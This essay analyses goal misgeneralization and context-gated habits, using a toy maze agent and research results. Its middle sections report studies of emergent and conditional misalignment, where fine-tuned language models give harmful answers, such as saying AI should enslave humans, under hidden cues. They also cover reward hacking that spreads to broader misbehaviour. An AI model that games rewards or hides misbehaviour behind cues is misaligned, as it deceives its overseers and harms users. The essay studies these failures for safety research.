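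This correction worked less well than the one in CoinRun, perhaps because following the proxy lost less reward, although Langosco and colleagues did not test this. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the only coin loses all 10 points. A mouse that heads for the upper right and then looks for the cheese loses only a few steps. The discount factor in these experiments was 0.999, so a ten-step detour reduced the value of the cheese by about 1%. Training on a small region therefore hardly penalizes the narrower proxy "go to the upper right, then find the cheese".

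### Surplus keys and a wall with nothing behind it

Langosco and colleagues also built a version of the keys-and-chests game, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Its average reward was much lower than in training.

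The top right corner of the screen displayed the keys that the agent already held. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach those images while a chest stood unopened, which suggests that it was responding to the look of a key. "Collect every key" is therefore only an approximate description of what it had learned. The researchers didn't train this agent further on mazes with plentiful keys, so the experiment shows the original proxy but not how it changes under correction.

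They examined the CoinRun agent in more detail. Like the mouse in the first section, it had a critic as well as an actor, the network that chooses actions. To see what the critic responded to, they compared its forecasts for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The forecast was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

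To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The critic's forecast was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

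Training could not have revealed this difference, because the level had always ended at the coin beside the wall. "Go right" and "go to the wall" required different actions only when the agent could pass through the wall. The actor and the critic had thus learned different proxies from the same levels. This complicates correction, because training rates the actor's steps partly by the critic's forecasts. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor might learn a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

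### Partly corrected proxies

The CoinRun and corner-maze results are averages over many test levels, so they can't show whether a partly corrected agent fails a little everywhere or completely in certain places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped the failures of a mouse that looks for cheese by keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, moving the cheese to each of 122 positions, and recording the reward for each.

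As levels with displaced cheese became more common in training, the mouse succeeded at a larger share of positions. Partial correction can therefore shrink the part of the maze where a proxy causes failure without eliminating it. The remaining failures arose because counterexamples were rare, not because any positions were excluded, since these training levels could place the cheese anywhere. However, each map shows only one trained agent, so its exact pattern may be partly due to chance.

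Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, gradually corrected a habit in a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model could search the web or run Python code, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers. In training, factual questions came with an instruction to put the final answer inside certain tags, but mathematical problems did not. Web searches help with factual questions, and the model began to search more often when it saw the instruction, even on mathematical problems, where searching doesn't help.

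The researchers then attached the instruction to math problems in part of the training data, which broke the link between instruction and search. They tested each trained model on the same problems with and without the instruction. The table gives the increase in searches due to the instruction, in percentage points, on problems from DeepMath, which they had also used for training, and from GSM8K, which they had not.

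| Share of instructed training questions that broke the link | Increase on DeepMath | Increase on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

With 10% or 20% counterexamples, more than half of the effect remained on DeepMath and nearly all of it on GSM8K. At 30%, the effect disappeared. Yang and colleagues trained one model at each percentage, for only 30 steps, so the drop might occur at a different percentage if the experiment were repeated.

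These counterexamples also penalized the habit only weakly, because a model that searches, ignores the result and still answers correctly loses no reward. When the researchers subtracted half a point for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the increase fell to 0.0 points on DeepMath and 0.3 on GSM8K, even though the instruction accompanied only factual questions in training. They did not report which problems still triggered searches after partial correction, so the habit may have narrowed to certain kinds of problem or weakened on all of them.

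### Whether successive proxies converge

After the first round, the rules in the mouse's table get steadily better, and in that small world the designers would reach the intended goal with enough corrections. Each correction raises the number of chests up to which the mouse behaves properly, and once that limit reaches eleven, the rule is right for all 144 combinations.

Convergence can also be much faster. The mouse with the weights *k*, *u* and *x* took too many keys in the maze with four keys and two chests. If the designers add that maze to the training set, training must also make a surplus key unattractive when the mouse holds only two, so *k* = −1. Together with the earlier conditions, this leaves *k* = −1, *u* = 2 and *x* = 0 as the only solution. A key is then worth 1 if a chest is free for it and −1 if not, which is the intended goal. Two kinds of counterexample were enough because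 the model had only three features and the levels varied them separately.

CoinRun fits this pattern for position. Random placement varied the coin's position over the whole level at once, so an agent that had learned a narrower rule about position would soon have lost reward. Placing the cheese in small regions around the corner varied its position much less. Designers who know which feature the agent relies on can therefore expect better results from varying it across its full range than from repeatedly adding the latest failure to the training set.

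Correction does not help with a feature that stays constant during training, as in the earlier example of the lights. Suppose the mouse's network has one feature for "a chest is free for this key" and another for "a chest is free for this key and the lights are on". If every training maze is lit, the two always occur together, so the updates divide the weight of 2 equally between them. In a dark maze only the first is present, so a key that the mouse needs is worth −1 + 1 = 0, and the mouse no longer has any reason to fetch it.

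Narrowing also weakens the pressure for further correction. If the designers choose mazes at random from the 144 combinations, the original habit fails in 46% of them and the last rule in the table fails in only 10%. As errors become rarer in training, they reduce the average reward less, and a tester is less likely to see one. Errors can still be common after deployment. A mouse that follows the last rule and is then deployed only in mazes with twelve keys and eight chests will collect four useless keys every time.

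## How a habit survives behind a context gate

Training on counterexamples can also leave a habit completely intact outside the levels that correct it. The mouse then has a context-gated habit, which has the form

π(x) = h(x) if g(x) is true, and i(x) otherwise.

Here *x* is the mouse's situation, *h* is the habit, *i* is the intended policy, and *g* is the gate, a test on the situation. This policy earns full reward in training as long as the gate is false in every training situation where the habit would lose reward. It is less simple by some measures because it needs a test as well as two courses of action.

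### Two gates that fit the same levels

In the maze example from before, keys are either plentiful (ten keys and three chests) or scarce (five keys and ten chests). Suppose the old mazes all have scarce keys and white floors, and the designers then add mazes with plentiful keys that happen to have red floors. At least two gates fit all of these mazes, since the mouse could follow its habit unless keys outnumber chests or unless the floor is red. The table gives the number of keys the mouse picks up.

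| Level | Intended goal | Habit unless keys are plentiful | Habit unless the floor is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: scarce keys, white floor | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Added: plentiful keys, red floor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Untried: scarce keys, red floor | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Untried: plentiful keys, white floor | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Untried: scarce keys, white floor, 8 keys already in hand | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The gate on plentiful keys matches the intended behaviour in all four combinations of keys and floor, because collecting every key is correct when keys are scarce. It goes wrong only when something other than a plentiful supply makes a key useless, for example when the mouse starts with eight keys and needs just two more.

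Floor colour has nothing to do with whether a key is useful, so the gate on red floors works only while red floors mark the corrective levels. A single maze with plentiful keys and a white floor is enough to reveal the gate.

### How a correction attaches to a context

The updates that weaken the habit all come from the added mazes. Each update adjusts the active connections roughly in proportion to how active they are. The red floor is in view during each update, so the network can learn to suppress the habit in response to the red floor as well as it can in response to the surplus of keys.

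A small model shows how the two features might share the work. Suppose the mouse holds three keys, and it goes on collecting if the score

z = b + pP + rR

is positive and stops if the score is negative. The number *b* is the general pull of keys, which is present in every maze. *P* is the strength of the network's signal for plentiful keys, *R* is the strength of its signal for a red floor, and each is zero when the feature is absent. Training adjusts *b* and the weights *p* and *r*. A mouse with the old habit has *b* = 1 and *p* = *r* = 0, so it always goes on collecting.

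Training must now keep *z* at 1 in the old mazes and lower it to −1 in the added ones. We assume it does this with the smallest possible change in the weights, as in Brown and Young's model. The old mazes keep *b* at 1, so the other two terms must sum to −2 in the added mazes. If both signals have strength 1, the features share the correction equally and each weight becomes −1.

But the signal for the floor may well be stronger, because a red floor fills much of the image, while noticing a surplus of keys requires comparing two quantities. If *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, each update changes *r* three times as much as *p*, and *r* is also multiplied by a signal three times as strong. The weights end at *p* = −0.2 and *r* = −0.6, so the floor supplies −1.8 of the required −2. In a maze with plentiful keys and a white floor, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the mouse keeps collecting as before.

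More training on the same levels wouldn't help, because once the score reaches −1 in the added mazes, no error remains to correct and *p* stays at −0.2. Adding a maze with plentiful keys and a white floor would help. It requires 1 + *p* = −1, which gives *p* = −2 and leaves *r* = 0. Painting the floors of all the mazes at random has the same effect.

The gate in this model is cruder than the one in the formula. In a red maze with scarce keys the score is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the mouse stops at three keys although it needs all five. A larger network could compare keys with chests only on red floors, which would match the formula exactly.

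Throughout the correction, the pull *b* never changed. Psychologists have found something similar in extinction, which means withholding a reward until an animal stops responding for it. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food until pressing became a habit, so that they kept pressing even after the experimenters had made the food repellent to them. The rats learned the habit in one box, then stopped pressing in a second box that looked and smelled different, where pressing brought no food. Back in the first box they pressed again, still out of habit. Psychologists call this return renewal, and Bouton concludes that extinction inhibits a response in a particular context without erasing it. Pressing also returned in a third box, but there the rats pressed less if the food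 repelled them, so the habit itself had not carried over. One explanation for renewal is latent-cause inference. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, propose that after an abrupt change an animal infers a new hidden cause and stores a separate memory for it, leaving the old memory intact. A gradual change should instead alter the old memory. They taught rats to fear a tone that came with shocks, then removed the shocks either gradually or all at once, always in the same box. After two reminder shocks, the rats in the gradual group froze for 32% of the tone, compared with 54% for those whose shocks had stopped at once. The explanation is still in dispute. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, report that mice can lose an extinguished memory under conditions in which latent-cause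 models predict that it will persist.

### Shared features in the training of language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. The examples in a dataset also share incidental features, as the added mazes share a red floor. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that models learn to use these features to decide which behaviour to apply. In their account, the data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop.

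For example, when the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct sum. The error can't be in the arithmetic, so something about the form of the question apparently triggered a tendency to contradict the user, which is useful when the user is wrong.

Murray and colleagues built a program that searches for such cases. It composes prompts from a list of features, has a language model score the responses for a given fault, and favours the features of the worst cases in the next round. When they searched for unwarranted contradiction, 52% of the final prompts produced it in Haiku 4.5 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. The program selected these prompts because they caused failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use. Rephrasing the prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly, so the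 failures depended little on exact wording.

The researchers could look for causes in Tülu 3 because its developers have released all its training data. They traced several of the model's faults to simple correlations in the datasets, and these faults remained after a later stage of reinforcement learning.

### Emergent misalignment

Other experiments test more directly whether benign training leaves unwanted behaviour behind a gate. Most begin with a model that a narrow task has made broadly harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

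As expected, the model then wrote insecure code. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI systems should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1. The researchers call this spread from a narrow task to broadly harmful behaviour "emergent misalignment".

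Training on answers with flawed code made the model broadly misaligned, but the same answers did not have this effect when the users in the training data asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the training examples matters as well as their content.

These models already behaved differently in different contexts. When a question asked for the answer as Python code, every model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had seemed unaffected. Models fine-tuned to continue number sequences with sinister associations were most misaligned when a question had the same structure as the training examples.

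### Benign data and the cues that get past it

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers try to counter emergent misalignment with benign training data. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each. They then repeated the test with a cue that resembled the harmful part of the training data.

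In their first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the other recipes were harmless. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With maritime versions of the questions, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making money in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

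No harmless recipe in the mixture involved fish, so a gate that allowed harmful behaviour only in contexts involving the sea fitted every training example, just as a gate on red floors fits every maze. But the harmful behaviour behind the gate extended beyond the poisoned fish dishes the model was trained on, to advice about work and leisure.

The second experiment mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Here the cue was an instruction to answer inside a template that looked like code.

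| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, code-like cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, code-like cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing in only 10% benign data was enough to make answers without the cue look safe. Raising the benign share from 10% to 80% hardly changed GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the cue, which fell from 25.0% to 22.3%. Some misalignment appeared with the cue even when insecure code made up just 5% of the data. These rates are averages across questions. On some questions, the rate with the cue was highest at an intermediate mixture, and the researchers could not attribute this to chance.

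In the third experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first only on insecure code and then only on benign conversations, as a developer might do after discovering the problem. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the cue, about ten times the rate without it. Both rates are tiny, and 0.41% is about ten of the 2,400 answers (100 answers to each of eight questions in three training runs). Without the cue, the model still looked safer than it was, but the later training had removed nearly all of the cued misalignment too.

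This second procedure used a higher proportion of insecure code than the 20% mixture (6,000 examples to 10,000 benign ones, or 38%), but it left a far lower rate under the cue, which suggests that order matters. Training on a mixture reinforces the harmful behaviour in its own context throughout, whereas in the sequence none of the later data supported that behaviour. The mouse's case is closer to the mixture, because the old mazes stay in the training set and the habit still earns full reward there. In the small model above, the old mazes hold *b* at 1.

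Dubiński and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning can fit the harmful examples either by changing a model's behaviour in general or by tying the change to features of the context. Benign data would then counteract the general change but not necessarily erase the one tied to context, which would explain why the gates form.

If this is right, the mouse with the gate on red floors would follow its habit in most new contexts, stopping only where a feature of the corrective levels is present, whereas their language models behaved well except where a feature of the harmful training was present. Someone who tried new contexts at random would probably discover the mouse's habit sooner than the language models' harmful behavior. Renewal in animals also depends on the original context. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats that had learned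 to expect sugar or alcohol reliably responded again when they returned to the place of learning, but did not reliably do so when they merely left the place of extinction.

### Gates that form on superficial features

A gate need not make sense to a person. Some developers also build one deliberately, using inoculation prompting. In the training examples, they include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they leave that instruction out when the model is in use. They hope the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and not show the behaviour without it.

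Dubiński and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 with 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed into about 3,000 ordinary examples. The inoculation instruction concerned role-play. Without inoculation, 31% of the trained model's answers to a question about its name contained "Hitler". With inoculation, the rate was at most 1% in seven of ten trained models when the instruction was absent. When the instruction was present, the rate was close to 100%.

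Other instructions also opened the gate, including some that resembled the original, some that meant the opposite, and some that only shared a few words with it. The results varied widely between training runs, and the same instruction could produce a rate of zero in one model and 90% in another. With a differently worded inoculation instruction, the gate opened only for close paraphrases. So the experiment shows that a gate can fit its intended boundary badly, but it doesn't show how well gates usually fit.

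They also retested the insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, which had seemed harmless in the earlier work. With a similar educational framing around the test questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a behaviour conditionalized to a pattern if it is much stronger with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. They argue that a behaviour can become conditionalized to any fixed pattern in the training data. In one experiment, they taught a model pairs of traits, such as answering in French and being playful, and put the same irrelevant statement in front of every training prompt. When the statement was missing at test time, the model showed some of the traits much less or not at all.

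The effect did not appear when the traits were writing in Spanish and writing in capitals. Irrelevant statements suppressed neither trait and even seemed to help both generalize. Riché and Warncke used small models and ran each condition once, so part of this inconsistency may be noise.

Riché and Warncke also tried a countermeasure, replacing a fixed inoculation instruction with thousands of rephrasings. This weakened the gate for the same reason that painting the floors at random weakens a gate on red. The wanted traits then appeared without the instruction, but in most of their experiments more of the unwanted ones did too. They conclude that some of inoculation's reported success comes from tying all kinds of behaviour to the training prompts.

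Training a model on its own answers can weaken a gate. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculation instruction. The exact instruction later produced misaligned answers to the test questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With self-written answers, instructions with a similar form or an opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

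This may be because a model's own answers require smaller corrections. In a further comparison of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment was higher when the training answers were less probable under the model.

Training on written reasoning also helped. Under the exact instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after ordinary training on another model's answers, and 3.1% after training on answers that included the reasoning behind them. The reasoning may have tied the wrong answers to the user's request, so that training would have changed the model's general character less. But the rate also fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the markers around it, so the content accounts for only part of the improvement.

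A more direct remedy is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting*, report that it reduces the misalignment brought out by an inoculation instruction or related cues. But developers need some idea of the cue to apply it. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who doesn't know the harmful training data is unlikely to guess the cue, and that searching every possible cue may be impractical. They suggest broader tests or an automated search like that of Murray and colleagues.

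### After reinforcement learning

None of the fine-tuning experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used it to train a model on coding tasks whose automatic grading had known flaws. The model learned reward hacking, exploiting the flaws to earn reward without solving the tasks. It then behaved badly in tests unrelated to coding.

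Dubiński and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models to give answers that people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. They report that misalignment fell to zero in tests that also resembled chats, but that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task in several steps and can use tools.

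The corrective examples were all chat-like, so a policy that behaved well in chats and as before elsewhere would have fitted them. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more diverse safety training was an effective remedy, which is consistent with the model having learned such a policy but does not show that the network contains a separate test for chats. The good behaviour may simply have weakened as situations became less similar to those in the safety training.

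MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%. This seems to conflict with the gates that Dubiński and colleagues found. One difference is that MacDiarmid and colleagues evaluated the model without the inoculation instruction, so their figure doesn't measure how much misalignment would return with it. Their model also trained on its own attempts and reasoned in writing throughout, both of which weakened the gates in the fine-tuning experiments. When they rewrote old attempts to include the instruction and fine-tuned a model on those, misalignment persisted, particularly in agentic tests.

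Attempts to repeat the first half of this work have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute used openly available models. Like the Anthropic team, they told the models about the possible hacks beforehand, either in the prompt or through invented documents. The models hacked consistently in most settings, but their misalignment was inconsistent. One of the most misaligned models, an Olmo 7B, failed a test about framing a colleague 65% of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of questions like those of Betley and colleagues.

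This gap between tests shows that a harmful tendency can be strong in one context and almost absent in another, even without corrective training. But Golechha and colleagues did not do safety training on chats after the hacking stage, so their results do not test the finding that such training leaves models misaligned in agentic tasks.

Reward hacking can also spread without broad misalignment. Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned to hack a varied set of coding environments through reinforcement learning alone, with no documents or hints about the hacks. They hacked more often in new environments, chiefly those that resembled their training, but tests of their general behaviour showed essentially no new misalignment. Both models did become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Learning to hack therefore does not automatically produce the broad misalignment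 that RLHF hid from Anthropic's chat tests. Whether it does may depend on how a model learns.

### A trained trait and a means that became a habit

These language-model studies show the gating of trained traits, but not of a habit that began as a means to a goal. Insecure code, poisoned recipes and harmful advice never helped a model achieve what its developers wanted. Reward hacking did bring reward, but only because the grading was faulty. In the mouse's case, the reward is correct and collecting keys did help it open chests.

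The data in the mixture experiments were conditional. A model that fitted them had to write insecure code for coding requests and give helpful answers to other questions, so some kind of gate was almost unavoidable. The mouse's training levels do not require a gate, because under the intended goal the mouse takes every key when keys are scarce and stops when it has enough, and this single rule fits both the old mazes and the new ones. We therefore cannot use the high rates under a cue in the mixtures to estimate how often a mouse would end up with a gate.

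The experiments in which benign training came second avoid this problem, because nothing in the later data encouraged the harmful behaviour. Their results differ, however. After fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 under the cue, while after RLHF on chats, up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some of Anthropic's agentic tests.

The closest case in a language model is the web-search habit that Yang and colleagues corrected, because searching did help with factual questions. The instruction that triggered the habit on mathematical problems acted as a gate, but enough counterexamples removed the instruction's effect.

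Bouton's rats come closest to the mouse in how the habit began. They first pressed the lever to get food, kept pressing when they no longer wanted the food, and resumed pressing in the box where they had learned the habit. Their correction was simpler than the mouse's because no press brought food in the second box, so they could stop pressing there altogether. The mouse must keep collecting keys in the corrective levels and stop at the right number. In learning to do that, it might learn to compare keys with chests, which would make the old habit unnecessary.

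## When a finite set of environments is enough

A patched policy can do anything in an untried level because nothing connects its behaviour there to its behaviour in training. Some mathematical results assume such a connection, which allows finitely many environments to determine, or nearly determine, what an agent has learned. The scope of each result depends on the connection it assumes.

### When deployment resembles training

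Learning theorists usually assume that the levels an agent meets after training come from the same distribution as its training levels. Suppose the designers draw *m* levels independently from this distribution, and the mouse handles every one correctly. Its error is the probability that it mishandles another level drawn the same way.

A limit on this error follows from the policy's description length, the number of bits *K* needed to specify it in a code that the designers fixed before drawing the levels. Take any policy whose error exceeds some number *x*. It handles one random level correctly with probability below 1 − x, and all *m* of them with probability below (1 − x)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−xm). There are at most 2ᴷ policies with descriptions of *K* bits. The chance that even one policy among them has an error above *x* and still fits all *m* levels is therefore at most 2ᴷ exp(−xm).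 Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for *x* gives

x = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every *K*-bit policy that fits the training levels has an error of at most *x*. Learning theorists call this an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, because it is tighter for policies with shorter descriptions. For *K* = 100 and δ = 0.05, about 7,231 levels lower the bound to 1%.

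The bound covers all short surviving policies at once, so it holds whether the mouse has learned the intended goal, a narrower proxy or a gated habit. It does not account for how well the levels are chosen. For the 244 rules in the earlier conjunction example, it requires about 850 random levels, although three well-chosen ones were enough to identify the right rule. For a network with a million weights of 16 bits each, it requires about 1.1 billion levels, unless the trained network can be described much more briefly than by listing its weights.

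An error of 1% can still be concentrated in one kind of environment. Suppose brown mazes with surplus keys make up 0.1% of the training distribution. A mouse that wrongly makes the full tour in all of them has an error of only 0.1%. If half the mazes in deployment are brown with surplus keys, the mouse fails half the time.

Designers can allow for such a shift if they know its size. When no kind of level is more than *c* times as common in deployment as in training, the error in deployment is at most *c* times the error in training. Here *c* is 500, so a deployment error of 1% requires a training error of 0.002%, for which the bound gives about 3.6 million levels. If training never includes brown mazes with surplus keys, no value of *c* is large enough, and adding more random levels doesn't help.

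Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, bounds the error of a classifier that trains on several distributions and then faces new ones. One term in the bound is the average distance between the training and test distributions, and Zheng concedes that a learner can't reduce this distance without access to the test data. The rest of the bound is doubtful because its proof assumes that one rule fitted to all the training distributions has no higher training loss than separate rules fitted to each, which is generally false. The distance term doesn't depend on that assumption.

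### Inferring a reward from chosen environments

When many rewards fit an agent's behaviour in one environment, an observer using inverse reinforcement learning can put the agent in another one. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of environments is enough if the observer can design them freely.

In Amin and Singh's setting, an agent moves among *d* states, and each state *s* has a reward R(*s*). The observer chooses how actions lead from one state to another, then sees the agent's whole optimal policy. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment on those states. They prove that this happens exactly when the two rewards match after each is rescaled to have a lowest value of 0 and a highest value of 1. An observer can therefore learn at most the rescaled reward from behaviour. Their main theorem is that, for any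 reward that isn't constant, the observer can estimate the rescaled reward to within ε in every state, using a number of environments that grows only as log(*d*/ε).

The observer begins by finding the best state. In each environment, the states form pairs, and the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each round halves the number of candidates, and a similar set of rounds finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the observer then lets the agent either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α until the agent is indifferent, the observer learns where the state's reward lies between 0 and 1. This search can run for all the states in parallel. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, each of the three stages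 takes seven environments, so 21 are enough.

In practice, experimenters can seldom choose which state each action leads to. If they can only move the walls of a maze, they may try every layout and still be unable to distinguish some rewards. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new environment so that, whatever the agent does, its behavior eliminates as many of the remaining rewards as possible. They prove that this method eliminates almost as large a volume of candidate rewards as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more environments. In their test, a 10-by-10 maze had one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 point, and the rest worth nothing. With a single layout, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5 points on average.

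### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues need only two environments because their agent's behaviour is more informative. The agent receives a bonus for varying its actions, and the size of the bonus depends on a known number λ. It therefore takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies of its actions show how strongly it prefers one to another.

One environment is still not enough. Let π be any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and let *v* be any function that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward makes π optimal and *v* the resulting value of each state:

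f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′.

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. Because *v* can be anything, the observer has one unknown number for every state.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and a mouse beside a key picks it up 73% of the time and walks past it otherwise. The log odds are about 1, so picking up the key is better by about 1. But the key may be worth 1 in itself, or it may be worth nothing in itself and raise the mouse's expected discounted future reward by that much. A second mouse with the same reward and a discount factor of 0 would distinguish the two cases, because it ignores the future. It would still take the key 73% of the time if keys were rewarding in themselves, but only 50% of the time if they were just useful for opening chests.

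The general theorem concerns two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. It requires their environments to be value-distinguishing, which means that the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

can hold for every state and action only if w₁ or w₂ is constant. If the observer knows both policies and the environments are value-distinguishing, then either no reward is consistent with both agents' behaviour, or the reward is determined up to an added constant.

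*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition through reward shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing the best behaviour. If shaping could turn the true reward into the same alternative in both environments, the behaviour would fit both rewards equally well. Requiring the shaped rewards to match gives one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds when actions have varied enough effects. Cao and colleagues warn that the answer may still be unstable if the equations are nearly redundant, because an observer can only estimate the policies.

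### One reward in every environment

Both theorems assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment and that the observer knows what the states are. A mouse with a context-gated habit can violate these assumptions. Suppose the observer records the mouse's position, the keys and the chests, but not the colour of the walls. The mouse acts in grey mazes as if only chests mattered, and in brown mazes as if every key mattered too. Usually no single reward on the recorded states fits both behaviours. In Cao and colleagues' theorem, this is the case where no consistent reward exists. In Amin and Singh's setting, a constant reward always fits because it makes every policy optimal, and it may be the only reward that fits.

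The observer would at least know from a failure of this kind that something is missing. But if all the chosen environments have grey walls, the behaviour fits "open chests" perfectly, and the observer wrongly concludes that the goal is also "open chests" in brown mazes.

The observer could instead include wall colour in the state. A gated habit can then be optimal for a single reward, such as one given for surplus keys only in brown-walled mazes, and the theorems can recover that reward. But the theorems assume that the agent's policy is known in every state, which now includes brown-walled mazes with surplus keys, so no untried situation would remain in which a patched policy could differ. For an agent that sees through a camera, nobody can list every state, let alone observe the agent in all of them.

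Instilling a goal also differs from inferring one, because designers already know the reward and have to produce an agent that pursues it. Good behaviour in training doesn't show that the agent optimizes any single reward outside training.

The theorem would help the designers if they could guarantee by other means that a trained agent acts optimally for some non-constant reward on 100 known states, whatever the environment. If the agent also behaved in the 21 environments exactly as an agent with the designers' reward would, its own reward would have to be close to theirs after rescaling. Twenty-one environments would then be enough to determine the goal, but only because the designers had already ruled out every policy that lacks a unified goal.

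### Features that predict equally well everywhere

Research on supervised learning offers a way to use several environments without a complete list of states. The idea is that a feature that matters should predict the right answer equally well in every environment, while an incidental feature should be more reliable in some than in others. For example, a surplus of keys indicates in every maze that the mouse should stop collecting them, but a red floor indicates this only in some mazes.

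*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training method. One part of the model extracts features from the input, and a classifier predicts from them. The method looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments invariant risk minimization needs. In their model, invariant features have the same relation to the correct label in every environment, while the relation of *d* environmental features to the label varies. The input mixes the two kinds, and the learner has unlimited examples from each of *E* environments. If the mixing is linear and *E* is greater than *d* (at least 101 environments for 100 environmental features), then under mild conditions every solution with a nonzero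 classifier ignores the environmental features and works in all possible environments. If *E* is at most *d*, and the average values of the environmental features are linearly independent across environments, some solution uses those features and has lower training error than the best solution that ignores them, so the method selects a wrong solution.

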